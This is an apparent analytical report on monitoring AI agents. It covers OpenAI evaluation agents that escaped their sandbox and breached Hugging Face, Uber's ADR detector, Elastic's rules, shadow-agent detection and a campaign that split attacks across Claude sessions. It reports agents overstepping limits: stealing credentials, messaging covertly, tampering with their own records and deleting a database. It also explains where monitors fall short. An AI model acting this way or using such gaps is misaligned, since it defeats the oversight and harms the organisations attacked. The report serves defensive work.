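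False alarms are especially likely in a hacking test, because an agent doing what the test requires will write about breaking into software. OpenAI reports that the safeguards in its public products would have flagged agents' responses in ExploitGym as unsafe. But if those safeguards flag hacking in general, they would also stop the legitimate attempts the test is meant to measure. The monitor therefore has to distinguish an attack on the assigned program from an attack on a neighboring server.

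A related safeguard, called auto-review, may do this better because it considers actions individually. A second model checks tool calls that need elevated permissions before they run, so it could block an action before it does damage. In preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested, but OpenAI again doesn't report how often it flags harmless ones.

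In the outside investigation, Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which is another reason for caution about AI reviewers. They were asking it to explain a complex incident, which is harder than flagging a suspicious step, so a dedicated monitor could be more reliable. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that recognising misbehaviour in one transcript is very different from raising useful alerts across millions.

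Staff can make a bad decision even when an alert is correct. On June 27, they received an alert and discovered the message board, but let the evaluation continue. OpenAI has since made pausing the activity the default response to the most severe alerts, unless responders can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The new rule might have stopped the evaluation in June, but only if staff had treated unauthorised messages between agents as a severe problem.

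Thirty minutes is also a long time compared with how fast agents can act. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitor finding a problem, so an hour could pass before they pause the activity. On July 11, an agent posted Hugging Face's production credentials to the board 26 minutes after it first extracted information from the company's servers. OpenAI is working on ways to stop evaluations automatically if staff don't respond quickly.

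### Later changes at OpenAI

OpenAI now requires monitoring of model reasoning in all training and evaluation that involves tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also runs high-risk code in separate virtual machines, which isolate it more strongly than containers do, and restricts their network access at two independent layers. If agents break through one layer, the other should still keep them off the internet.

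In September, OpenAI introduced a process for investigating and disclosing misbehaviour by its models, which it describes in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. It also released six reports of concerning behaviour from the previous six months.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a monitoring system with several stages. Small detectors read the model's internal activity, a second model reviews its behaviour, and automated investigators examine suspicious cases before people respond. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. It also audits current internal traffic, which includes the ordinary work on which a monitor could raise false alarms.

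OpenAI also created offline environments for training its most advanced models and used its strongest models to look for ways out. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, also from October, describes their findings, including escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. OpenAI has since resumed frontier training with stronger defences.

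## Hugging Face, July 2026: how the intruding agents were found

Hugging Face stopped the break-in and told the public about it before OpenAI's staff traced it to their own agents on July 20. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described the intruder as an autonomous AI agent system, but the company did not yet know who had sent it or which model it used.

Hugging Face followed with a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the timeline's summary, which gives a total of about 17,600 recovered actions in about 6,280 clusters. The timeline refers to a single "agent", although hundreds of agents took part.

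### From one dataset to several clusters

After leaving OpenAI's network through its package server, the agents took over a code-testing service that a customer of the cloud provider Modal had left open to the public. From there, they attacked Hugging Face, where programs called workers automatically process the datasets that users upload. The agents exploited one flaw by uploading datasets that made a worker return its own files, including passwords and source code. They used a second flaw to run code inside the worker.

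After that, they relied mostly on stolen credentials. They used one to create highly privileged workloads on 11 servers, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*. They used another to register devices on the company's private network 181 times.

The most damaging credential belonged to an internal connection service, which used it for several clusters (groups of servers managed together). noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that the credential gave the agents administrator access to these clusters at 22:43 UTC on Saturday, July 11. According to the newsletter tl;dr sec, this was less than 13 hours after the agents gained their first foothold, so they probably gained it that Saturday.

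noze also gives the number of actions per day:

| Day | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday, July 9 | 3,779 | Setting up the outside base and ways to communicate |
| Friday, July 10 | 1,135 | Gathering information |
| Saturday, July 11 | 7,677 | Taking over servers and joining the private network |
| Sunday, July 12 | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials and reaching source code |
| Monday, July 13 | 1,130 | Copying data out, trying to keep access, cleaning up |

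About 66% of the actions happened on the weekend. Many of the earlier actions happened on the outside base, where Hugging Face's tools could not record them.

The agents read an internal database and some search records, but the only customer content they accessed was five datasets containing answers to hacking tests.

### How a language model helped find the intrusion

Hugging Face's ordinary security tools picked up signs of the break-in, including, according to noze, signals from the SIEM and from software that analyses running programs. But the agents' probes individually fell below the threshold for escalation, as Rob T. Lee, a co-author of the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), explains in an article for the training organisation SANS.

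Hugging Face's anomaly detection uses a language model to separate likely threats from daily noise in security telemetry. The company says it found the compromise by linking these signals when they may have belonged to the same attack.

A simplified example shows why correlation helps. Suppose a company has 1,000 machines and four detection rules, and each rule fires on 5% of healthy machines per day. Any one rule produces 50 false alerts a day, which is too many to investigate thoroughly. If the rules fire independently, all four will fire on the same healthy machine on the same day only about once every 160 days:

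1,000 × 0.05⁴ = 0.00625 false alerts a day

The company can therefore treat the combination as serious even though it would ignore each event alone. In practice the rules aren't independent, because one software update can set off several of them on many machines. A language model might identify the update from other log entries, or link two differently formatted records that concern the same credential. Fixed rules can do some of this too, but someone has to anticipate each connection and write a rule for it.

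The disclosure gives no false alarm rate for this system and doesn't compare it with fixed rules. It is good evidence that ordinary telemetry combined with a language model can detect an agent's break-in, but it doesn't show that the language model was necessary.

Sorting logs with a model also creates a weakness, because attackers can influence some of the text in those logs. The earlier experiment with misleading telemetry succeeded because agents acted on what they read. A model that can only label events is safer, although a planted entry might still cause it to label an attack as noise.

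### The alert that did not page anyone

The system identified the wider attack but did not mark the alert as critical, so it did not immediately page the on-call team. Hugging Face acknowledged that it lost valuable response time as a result, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. noze reports that the signals were never combined during the attack, which conflicts with Hugging Face's statement that correlation revealed the compromise. In both accounts, the alert's severity was too low.

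Hugging Face had missed earlier warnings. The agents repeatedly tried to make its servers send requests to addresses that should have been off limits. The company's controls blocked these attempts over several days, but nobody reacted, according to *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents*, by the security company Kaspersky. Kaspersky notes that SIEMs often file blocked attempts as purely informational. That is understandable, since a blocked attempt has done no harm and any public website receives many of them, but repeated attempts against one internal service can show that someone is looking for another way in.

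Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on a Thursday and said it had detected and responded to it "earlier this week", which suggests Monday, July 13. The agents' last recorded action was at 14:14 UTC that day, after the security team had cut their network access. Neither the disclosure nor the accounts by noze and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East give the hour of the first useful alert.

The company has since changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that the system raised the alert over the weekend and nobody acted on it until Monday, though the disclosure doesn't say so directly. Faster paging would have helped only if the system had also rated this alert as high-severity.

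The delay mattered because the agents had administrator access to several clusters from Saturday night until Monday, up to about 39.5 hours. An intruder who wanted to destroy data could have done so in that time. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, said, however, that these agents made every destructive request to the cloud provider in a mode that only simulates the result (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

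### Locking the agents out

Security staff shut down the vulnerable dataset service and cut off the agents' access to the internal network. They then closed both flaws in the service, revoked the stolen credentials and rebuilt the compromised servers. Deleting the agents' programs one at a time would have been unreliable, because the agents had set them up to return after being deleted.

Hugging Face replaced every credential and rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies, according to iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise*. The rebuild took longer than expected because the agents had left harmless code from hacking tests around the network. The code closely resembled rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence, and responders rebuilt any machine where they couldn't tell the difference.

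This was expensive, but it meant responders didn't have to understand every file or know who the intruder was or what it wanted. According to Willison, OpenAI later asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials that OpenAI's agents had used and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

Some ordinary controls had limited the damage before anyone responded. The agents twice failed to enter the main production database, which accepted connections only from approved network addresses. They gained write access to some of the company's source code and proposed a change, apparently to get the automated build system to run it and reveal more credentials, but execution controls blocked this. Staff later inspected every repository the agents could have reached, compared published software with the expected versions, and found no unauthorised changes.

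Other ordinary controls were missing. The connection service should have had a separate credential for each cluster, with narrower permissions. A worker that processes strangers' files did not need credentials that could control other servers. Hugging Face has since narrowed these permissions and blocked processing containers from reaching cloud credentials.

### Reconstructing 17,600 actions

While stopping the intrusion, the investigators retrieved some of the agents' logs from the outside base. They could match the commands in those logs with records from their own dataset workers and other systems. This was unusually good evidence, because most companies would have only their own records.

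The agents had also split up and encoded much of what they sent. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the exposed secrets. Investigators found the rest in the logs after working out the encoding. A DLP rule looking for readable passwords could not have matched these encoded secrets.

The number of actions was another problem. A single analyst spending one minute on each would need about 37 eight-hour days to read them all. Most of the actions had led nowhere, and Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face as saying that the successful path was "hidden inside the noise".

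Hugging Face therefore had AI agents analyse the full log. They reconstructed the order of events, listed the credentials the intruders had touched and separated real damage from distractions. The company says this took hours instead of days. It doesn't report how many mistakes the analysis contained, but investigators could check important findings against the company's records.

Elastic, which sells EDR and SIEM software, lists several clues that responders noticed in the noise, such as a command repeated seconds after it had worked, or a malformed command after a skilled move. One explanation is that several agents were working in parallel without knowing what the others had done. The later finding that hundreds took part makes this more plausible. Investigators could infer the agents' goal partly because they had the intruders' own logs, which contained the names of hacking tests.

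### When commercial models refused to help

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models. Investigators had to give them large amounts of real attack code and stolen data. Forlini reports that the models "refused a large part of that work" because of their safety guardrails.

As with the emails sent to Copilot, the text of a request doesn't show on its own whether the request is harmful. Malicious code may come from an attacker who wants to improve it or a defender who wants to know what it did, and a model has little reliable evidence of who is asking. If it trusted anyone who claimed to be responding to an incident, attackers would claim that too.

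Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Its weights are public, so Hugging Face could run it on its own machines. This also kept the attack data inside the company, including credentials that might still have worked.

Hugging Face recommends choosing and testing such a model before an incident, but says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on commercial models. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* gives similar advice and suggests testing any commercial model in an incident plan on real malicious files. A company could also arrange special access with a provider in advance, but Lee warns against treating that as a substitute for a tested model.

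This advice may be harder for smaller companies to follow. Hugging Face's business is hosting AI models, so it had the staff and hardware to set one up during an emergency. A smaller company might have to rent hardware, or hire an outside response firm and decide whether to let that firm see its credentials.

### The argument that existing tools are enough

Elastic makes the most detailed case that companies can detect attacks like this with existing tools. It goes through the break-in stage by stage and lists about 50 detection and prevention rules that it already ships. The table below gives some of them. In the rules' names, "Kubernetes" refers to software that manages containers across many servers, and "tailscaled" to a Tailscale program that connects a computer to a private network. Elastic doesn't list innocent explanations, so the ones in the table are illustrations.

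| What the agents did | Elastic rule | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ran code in a dataset worker | Suspicious Child Execution via Web Server | A processing job starts a helper program |
| Created privileged workloads | Kubernetes Privileged Pod Created | Administrators install monitoring software |
| Collected stored credentials | Kubernetes Rapid Secret GET Activity Against Multiple Objects | A new service starts up and loads its settings |
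| Joined the private network | Potential Tunneling via Tailscaled | An engineer connects for remote work |
| Sent data through public websites | DNS Request to Suspicious File Upload/Download Service | An employee shares a large file |

Elastic recommends watching for outcomes, such as a program collecting credentials or contacting an unusual address, even when the program is an approved agent. This fits the evidence from Hugging Face well because a dataset worker has a narrow job, so it is unusual for one to create privileged containers, whereas it was not unusual for Replit's coding agent to change a database.

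Others agree that the methods were familiar. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center's article, they were mundane, and the new part was an agent combining them without supervision. noze argues that the serious damage came from ordinary mistakes with credentials, such as sharing one between clusters. If so, companies can prevent much of the harm with measures they already know about.

The SANS article came out before the July 27 timeline and is partly out of date. It advised readers to treat OpenAI's story as marketing until someone corroborated it. Hugging Face's timeline and the outside investigation have since largely corroborated it. The article also reassured readers that the strongest models could solve only 10–20% of tasks in tests such as ExploitGym, but OpenAI's models had together solved 78% of ExploitGym's tasks before the incident.

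A more basic limitation of Elastic's list is that a rule helps only if the company has switched it on and collects the records it needs. The rule then has to fire, and the resulting alert has to be given the right priority and reach someone who acts on it. Elastic's article covers only the start of this process. Elastic replayed the attack with mock data based on public reports, so the test doesn't show how the rules would have performed among Hugging Face's normal activity. Elastic says it isn't claiming complete coverage, but it sells the rules, so it has a commercial reason to present them as the answer.

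The rules might also have missed the agents' first success, in which the worker opened its own files and returned their contents as if they were part of a dataset. No new program started, so a rule about unexpected programs had nothing to detect. Elastic has other rules that detect reads of sensitive files, but a worker may need to read some of its own credentials to do its job. The support agent in the earlier example similarly had permission to read a private key.

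Later steps were easier to notice. The agents had created a privileged container by 19:53 UTC on Saturday, nearly three hours before they gained administrator access to several clusters. If a rule had paged someone when the container was created, the responder would have had a realistic chance of cutting off the first server within that interval. However, OpenAI's staff took longer than that to respond to their July 19 alert.

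Paging someone for every such event is impractical if most of them are harmless. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that AI-related security alerts rose 685% from February to June 2026, and that 94.1% were noise. At those rates, a team with 100 alerts in February would have had 785 in June, including about 46 genuine risks and 739 false or unimportant alerts. Switching on 50 more rules could make this worse unless the company has a good way to sort and combine the results. Elastic accepts this and recommends using language models for the sorting, so the "existing tools" it describes include a recent addition.

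The Cloud Security Alliance disagrees, arguing in its post-mortem that traditional detection and response tools struggle against AI agents and that basic security measures alone cannot stop them. Agents differ from human intruders mainly in speed and persistence. Hugging Face said that attacks at machine speed make "ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The agents could keep trying with little effort and found the shared credential within hours, whereas a human intruder might have given up after a few dozen failures or needed days to find it.

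Both sides can cite this incident. Hugging Face's telemetry contained enough evidence to detect the attack, which is consistent with Elastic's argument. But its staff received the alert too late to stop the agents from taking over several clusters, and they needed AI to make sense of the logs. Better credentials would have slowed the agents down whether or not anyone read the alert, so the Alliance's doubts about basic measures are a better reason not to rely on them alone than to give them low priority.

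Lee also suggests planting fake credentials and systems, another measure that predates AI agents. Employees have no reason to use a fake key, so an alert that someone has tried it is much more likely to indicate an attack than an alert about a privileged container. Lee argues that agents can't easily tell fakes from real ones, and the intruding agents tried many of the credentials they found. He gives no measurements of how often agents use the fakes, and staff would still have to respond quickly to an alert.

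### Why an outside intruder is easier to detect

The Hugging Face agents had to break in, so they produced many events outside the company's normal work. They registered unknown devices on a private network, used a worker's credentials from outside and created containers that nobody had requested. A human intruder using the same methods would leave much the same traces. Security tools could flag these events without access to the agents' prompts or reasoning.

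An agent that a company has installed may not need to do any of this. Copilot already had permission to read the files that EchoLeak could expose, and Replit's agent already had access to the database it deleted. Hugging Face's success is therefore weak evidence that the same tools would detect a company's own agent misusing its access.

The agents' many failed attempts also helped Hugging Face's system detect the intrusion, because they gave it more signals to correlate. An agent that started with a valid credential, or found the right path sooner, would have left fewer. Kaspersky points out that noise can also hide an attack, and here the failures made the few important actions harder to find among thousands of others.

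## Monitoring agents on company computers: the Uber deployment

Hugging Face's tools caught agents that had broken in from outside, whereas Uber's system, Agentic AI Detection and Response (ADR), monitors agents that employees use with permission. Uber has published the most detailed account of this kind of monitoring. The paper *ADR*, which researchers at Uber, MIT and Oxford presented in May 2026, covers more than ten months of use on over 7,200 computers, with more than 10,000 agent sessions a day. Most of the agents are coding assistants such as Cursor and Claude Code, which work under an employee's own account.

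### What EDR misses about agents

Uber's researchers argue that EDR can record that an agent wrote a file but not why, because it doesn't collect the employee's prompt, the model's reasoning or the earlier tool calls. In a post quoted in *It's 11 PM; do you know what your agents are up to?*, Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, wrote that the intent, which separates malicious actions from benign ones, is invisible.

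EDR can still detect some of what agents do. Uber's slides for *ADR* describe an agent that could not log in because a certificate had expired. It should have asked the employee to log in again. Instead it copied out credentials, found keys to other machines and started exploring those machines, which set off EDR alerts.

EDR may flag too much normal activity. The Hacker News describes a review of about 16.9 million security alerts, of which 73,000 came from the use of AI tools and agents. Only about 15 of those (0.02%) were real attacks. Coding agents start command shells, read stored credentials and open network tunnels as part of normal work, and detection rules can't distinguish this from the early stages of a break-in.

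Security companies often describe the gap in stronger terms, and many sell products to fill it. Chris Corde, SentinelOne's chief product officer, says of agents that "you can't actually see them with traditional EDRs" (Alspach, 2026, *SentinelOne’s Chris Corde On Why Traditional EDR Is ‘Flying Blind’*). SentinelOne had launched its own agent-monitoring product, also called Agentic Detection and Response, the week before. It combines records of prompts with the company's existing EDR software, so SentinelOne still treats EDR as part of the solution.

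CrowdStrike, a competitor that also has a product to sell, reports that agents now trigger 2.5 times as many leads for its threat hunters as humans do, and presents its endpoint records as the way to find agents. Uber has less reason to exaggerate because it gives much of ADR away, but the people who built ADR also tested it.

### How ADR reconstructs a session

Agent programs save their histories in files on the employee's computer. ADR's sensor reads these files and reconstructs each session, including prompts, the model's reasoning, tool calls and results. It also lists the software packages and tools available to the agent. The sensor runs once an hour and takes about 0.2 seconds each time.

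Many of the tool calls go through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The program an employee uses, such as Cursor, connects to one or more MCP servers, and each server offers the model a set of tools, such as ones for searching support tickets or querying a database. The model picks a tool based on the server's descriptions, and the program sends the call. The shared protocol saves developers from building a separate connection for every pair of agent and service. But outsiders write many of the servers, and a tool's code may not do what its description says. One public directory listed more than 16,800 MCP servers in 2025.

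EDR might show only that an agent contacted one of these servers, while ADR records which tool the agent called, what it sent and what came back.

Uber also considered a gateway, which sits on the network between the agents and their models or tools. A gateway is easier to build and could block a call before it goes through. But the researchers say it would require changes to the agent programs, would not work with responses that arrive piece by piece, and would miss context that exists only on the employee's computer.

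### Screening and investigation

Having a model study every session in depth would be expensive, so ADR works in two stages. In the published tests, GPT-4o did the first screening. It looked for signs such as requests involving credentials, changes in privileges and phrases typical of prompt injection, and was supposed to send uncertain cases to the second stage.

Claude Sonnet 4 then investigated the suspicious cases. It could read a tool's source code, check company policy and consult a library of known attacks. For example, if a tool called "format report" also uploaded the report to an unknown website, the model could find this in the source code even though the tool's name and description looked harmless.

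Uber fills part of that library with a separate program, the Explorer, which invents new attacks before the detector goes into use. It changes known attacks, tries the variants in a sandbox and scores each one:

F = ε × σ × τ^1.2

Here ε measures how far the attack got, σ how harmless it looked and τ how much damage it could do. Because of the exponent on τ, doubling the potential damage multiplies the score by about 2.3, while doubling ε or σ only doubles it. The best variants go on to the next round, and the most useful ones go into the library.

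The two stages together cost an average of 2.4 cents per test task. If real sessions cost the same, 10,000 a day would come to $240.

### Tests against other detectors

The researchers built a benchmark of 302 tasks, 42 of them malicious, using Uber's experience, published incidents and earlier benchmarks. An average task involved 28.5 tool calls. They ran ADR and three other detectors on it:

| Detector | Attacks caught, of 42 | False alarms, of 260 harmless tasks | Average time per task |
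|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | 28 (67%) | 0 | 18.5 s |
| ALRPHFS, which compares behaviour with known attack patterns | 17 (40%) | 34 | 9.2 s |
| GuardAgent, which checks actions against security policies | 9 (21%) | 30 | 9.4 s |
| LlamaFirewall, Meta's filter for prompts and agents | 8 (19%) | 40 | 93.8 s |

ADR did much better than the others, but it had an advantage because the same team built both the detector and the benchmark, partly from the same deployment. The 67% figure is also imprecise because the test included only 42 attacks. A larger test of the same kind could plausibly put it anywhere from about 50% to 80%. However, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are now old models, and newer ones might catch more.

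The results also varied by type of attack. ADR caught all nine attacks that tried to get around security controls or disrupt operations, but only one of the five that abused permissions. Five cases are too few for a reliable rate, but a weakness there would matter because permission abuse is where ordinary tools struggle most.

Some of the missed attacks never reached the second stage. Removing the screening and investigating every task raised detection from 67% to about 80%. It also added two false alarms, and the average task cost 29% more and took 52% longer. A company more worried about missed attacks than wasted time might accept these drawbacks.

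The source code mattered too. Without access to it, ADR caught only 57% of attacks, while removing the company policies made almost no difference.

ADR did better on AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection. It caught all 38 attacks and raised three false alarms on 55 harmless tasks. ALRPHFS also raised three false alarms but missed six attacks.

The team also staged an attack much like the earlier example of the planted support ticket. ADR flagged the injection, the reading of the credentials and the outgoing transfer, and connected the three. An investigator would need that explanation, but with an hourly sensor it would usually arrive after the credentials had been stolen.

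### From 260 test tasks to 10,000 sessions a day

The detector raised 40 false alarms in 260 harmless tasks, a rate of about 15%. At that rate, 10,000 harmless sessions a day would produce about 1,500 false alarms, which would make the detector useless for most security teams.

ADR's zero is much better, but it doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If the true rate were *p*, and the tasks were independent, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 260 harmless tasks would be:

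(1 − p)^260

This chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 1.15%, so the test rules out higher rates at 95% confidence. A rate just below 1.15% is still possible, which would mean up to 115 false alarms a day.

Uber's use of agents has also grown since the paper's figures. Its slides give more than 200,000 sessions a day in 2026, while State of AI's *Uber Open-Sources The Security System It Built* (2026) reports that Naga put the number at more than 50,000. Uber may have counted them differently. The table uses the higher figure to show what growth does to the workload:

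| Basis for the false alarm rate | Rate | False alarms in 10,000 harmless sessions | In 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaFirewall on Uber's benchmark | 15.4% | 1,500 | 31,000 |
| ADR on AgentDojo | 5.5% | 550 | 11,000 |
| Upper limit for ADR on Uber's benchmark | 1.15% | 115 | 2,300 |
| A rate ten times lower, for comparison | 0.115% | 12 | 230 |

At 30 minutes each, 115 false alarms would occupy about seven analysts for a full working day. The AgentDojo row implies even more false alarms, though the benchmark's harmless tasks may not resemble what Uber's employees do.

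Attacks are also much rarer in real use than in the benchmark, where about one task in seven was malicious. Suppose 10 of 10,000 daily sessions are attacks and ADR catches 67% of them. Staff would get about seven real alerts a day and 115 false ones, so only one alert in 18 would be real. If the false alarm rate were ten times lower and ADR still caught 67% of attacks, more than a third of alerts would be real.

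Uber's analysts judged 34% of the alerts they reviewed to be real problems and 49% to be false alarms. The other 17% were correct but harmless, mostly triggered by Uber's own security testers. The false alarms came largely from long, complicated sessions, such as an agent analysing a big codebase, and the researchers describe many of them as cautious referrals rather than plain mistakes.

A queue in which a third of the alerts matter is quite workable. But *ADR* doesn't give the total number of alerts, so readers can't calculate a false alarm rate per session from these percentages. The percentages also cover only the sessions that ADR flagged, so they don't measure how many attacks it missed in real use.

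### Leaked passwords and a simple filter

The most common real problem at Uber was credentials leaving the company. ADR found hundreds of serious cases in 26 categories, including long-lived credentials that sessions had sent to AI vendors and MCP servers. Staff had too many alerts to review by hand. By the time an alert appeared, the credential had often already reached an outside company, so Uber could only replace it.

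Uber therefore added a check that runs before a prompt leaves the computer. The check uses "hooks", which let a company run its own program at set points in an agent's work. Cursor and Claude Code introduced this feature in late 2025. Uber's program searches the prompt for strings that have the typical format of a credential or look unusually random, and can block the prompt if it finds any.

The check flagged 212 different strings, and 206 of them were real credentials, so its precision, the share of alerts that are correct, was 97.2%. Precision doesn't measure how many credentials the check missed, and some news coverage got this wrong. *It's 11 PM; do you know what your agents are up to?*, for example, reports that the software blocked 97.2% of secrets about to leave the laptop. If the check had missed 206 more credentials, its precision would still be 97.2%, but Uber would have stopped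 only half of the credentials.

This filter is close to an ordinary DLP rule and uses no language model. Uber improved on the ordinary rule by moving it to a place where the text is still readable and the program can still block it. Like other DLP rules, the filter can only catch data with a recognisable pattern.

Agents can also bypass data loss prevention (DLP) tools unintentionally. According to Uber's slides, some agents write software that streams data out of the company past these tools, and agents often can't tell which data is sensitive.

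Prompt injection, by contrast, was "surprisingly rare in production". Uber credits the companies that make the models and says the problem currently needs no further action. This is useful evidence about employees' coding agents because many reports on injection describe only demonstrations. It is weaker evidence about assistants that regularly read strangers' emails, and Uber acknowledges in the slides that outsiders can trick agents that deal with the public. The count also includes only the injections that ADR detects.

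Human approval did not provide much protection either. Some employees approved more than 50 actions in a session, and many consistently ran agents with approvals switched off and no sandbox. One agent that was supposed to delete folder "A" also deleted folder "A B". Someone reading the command carefully might have caught the mistake.

### Why ADR would not stop a fast failure

ADR's sensor runs hourly, which limits what ADR can contain. If a fault starts at a random time, the sensor next runs an average of 30 minutes later. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, and in the earlier spread model without checks, one fault reached 257 agents in five and a half minutes. An hourly run has only about a 9% chance of falling within those five and a half minutes, and the detector and the staff would still need time to respond.

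Running the sensor every minute would help with the slower cases, but would still be too late for PocketOS. Preventing that kind of loss requires checking the action before it runs, as Uber's credential filter does. Uber lists such real-time guardrails as future work for all its main concerns. Its public release of *ADR* includes the sensor, the benchmark and the detector, but not the prevention component or the Explorer.

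ADR also depends on the logs that agent programs keep. The documentation for Uber's *ADR Sensor* lists six programs, each with its own log format and its own code to read it. If an update changes the format, ADR could miss sessions until somebody fixes that code. An agent with an employee's permissions may also be able to change the files that record its history, and some of OpenAI's agents tampered with records of their own actions. A company could reduce this risk by comparing the logs with EDR's records.

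A research system, *AgentSight* (2025), monitors agents without relying on their logs. It uses eBPF, a technology for running small monitoring programs inside an operating system, to capture the text going to and from the model in readable form. It also records what the computer then does. It links the two by checking which program started which, how soon an action followed the model's response, and whether the same file name or command appears in both. *AgentSight* claims that this firmly establishes cause. That seems too strong, since the timing could be a coincidence, but a matching command that runs a moment later is good evidence.

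Collecting this much text creates a privacy problem. Uber keeps ADR's records for 13 months, removes secrets from them where it can, and restricts access to security staff. A smaller company would need similar rules before recording everything employees type into an assistant.

Uber also hasn't shown that ADR can detect a fault spreading from one agent to another. Its benchmark includes attacks in which malicious agents work together, but the published tests don't measure whether one agent's mistake reaches others or how quickly the detector would flag it. The researchers leave coordination between agents to future work, and linking evidence from separate sessions is itself difficult.

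### Finding agents that nobody approved

A company can't monitor an agent it doesn't know exists. CrowdStrike describes one customer that had counted 150 agents before CrowdStrike's staff found more than 500. Another customer had not approved any agent development but had over 70 agents running. CrowdStrike picked these examples to advertise a service, so they don't show what is typical, but employees can install a coding agent in minutes or write a simple one themselves.

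Canale and Soulis (2026) report an independent test in *Detecting Shadow AI*, published in November. They built Agent Detector, a free program that looks for unapproved agents on Windows computers. Security software can recognise a commercial agent by its name or installer, but it can't recognise a short script this way, even if the script sends requests to a model and runs the commands it gets back.

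Looking instead for behaviour, such as a program that holds an internet connection and also runs commands, would also flag ordinary software. If a script connects to a model, replacing the model's address with that of a software library turns it into a normal automation script with the same pattern of activity. Canale and Soulis call such pairs "behavioural twins", and no rule based only on the pattern of activity can tell them apart.

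Agent Detector therefore also checks whom the program is talking to, using a list of 184 addresses and address ranges of AI services. It combines this with other clues, such as settings files and the commands the program has started. The researchers tested it on 12 artificial agents and nine harmless programs, three of which were behavioural twins. They ran everything five times, and the table shows the result in most runs:

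| Method | Agents found, of 12 | Harmless programs flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Known program names | 0 | 0 |
| Behaviour, scripting programs only | 9 | 4 |
| Behaviour, any program | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

The first row looks worse than it would in a real company because none of the artificial agents was a known product; the name-based method did find real commercial agents on the same computer. The behaviour rules flagged all three twins, but also a routine software installation.

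The last row probably overstates Agent Detector's accuracy, because the researchers had corrected the tool after seeing it fail on some of these same programs. It found two of the 12 agents in only three of the five runs. With administrator rights, it found 11 of the 12. All the tests ran on a single workstation. Agent Detector raised no false alarms on nine programs, but by the same calculation as for ADR, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 28%. Canale and Soulis say the test is too small to rank detectors.

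Timing was the detector's biggest weakness. Many AI services share internet addresses with unrelated websites, so the detector has to check which domain names the computer recently looked up. The computer keeps these records for only one to five minutes. If an agent opens a connection and keeps it open for an hour, an hourly scan will usually come too late to identify it. The detector also missed an agent that ran for only five seconds and another that ran inside a virtual machine.

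In a separate experiment, the researchers scanned for an agent that connected only now and then, and found it in 15 of 40 scans. That rate may be enough for making an inventory. If such an agent worked all day and each of eight hourly scans had the same independent chance of finding it, at least one would do so about 98% of the time. An agent that an employee used for only an hour would have about a 38% chance of being found. The agent in the experiment used a service with its own address range, which made it easier to identify.

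Existing EDR tools could fill some of these gaps, because many of them record continuously. Canale and Soulis suggest, but didn't test, a rule that fires when a program looks up the address of an AI service and then starts a command shell. The rule could catch agents that run for only a few seconds, but it would also fire on every approved coding agent unless the company kept a list of exceptions.

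Microsoft's EDR product, Defender for Endpoint, already looks for agents on company computers. Canale and Soulis report that it works from a list of known products, so it would miss a script that an employee wrote. It also doesn't tell employees what it has found. Agent Detector shows employees a notice with the company's policy, which they must acknowledge, but never blocks anything. The researchers worry that blocking would drive people to personal devices, where the company would see even less.

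Finding an agent still doesn't give the company a record of its prompts or reasoning. A home-made script may keep no history, in which case ADR's sensor has no log to read. The company would then have to move the employee to a program it can monitor, add logging to the script, or limit what the script's account can do.

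## Detecting attacks spread over many sessions

Uber's ADR judges each agent session, meaning one conversation or task, separately. An attacker can evade this kind of monitoring by splitting a harmful job across many sessions, so that each looks like ordinary work. In September 2025, Anthropic found a group of hackers doing this with its coding agent, Claude Code.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

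Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

The group built a program that gave technical tasks to many copies of Claude and combined the results. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the hackers told Claude it was helping with defensive security testing. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the major steps, making perhaps four to six decisions per campaign, according to Anthropic's shorter announcement of the same name. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, said that people built the program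 and that building it was the hardest part (CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*).

Anthropic attributes its detection of the campaign to the "sustained nature of the attack". It doesn't say which monitor raised the alarm or how long the hackers had been active by then. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav et al., 2026) says the company pieced together evidence from separate sessions, but Anthropic's report doesn't say this. The volume of requests alone may have been enough to reveal the campaign, because at its peak it made thousands of them, often several per second.

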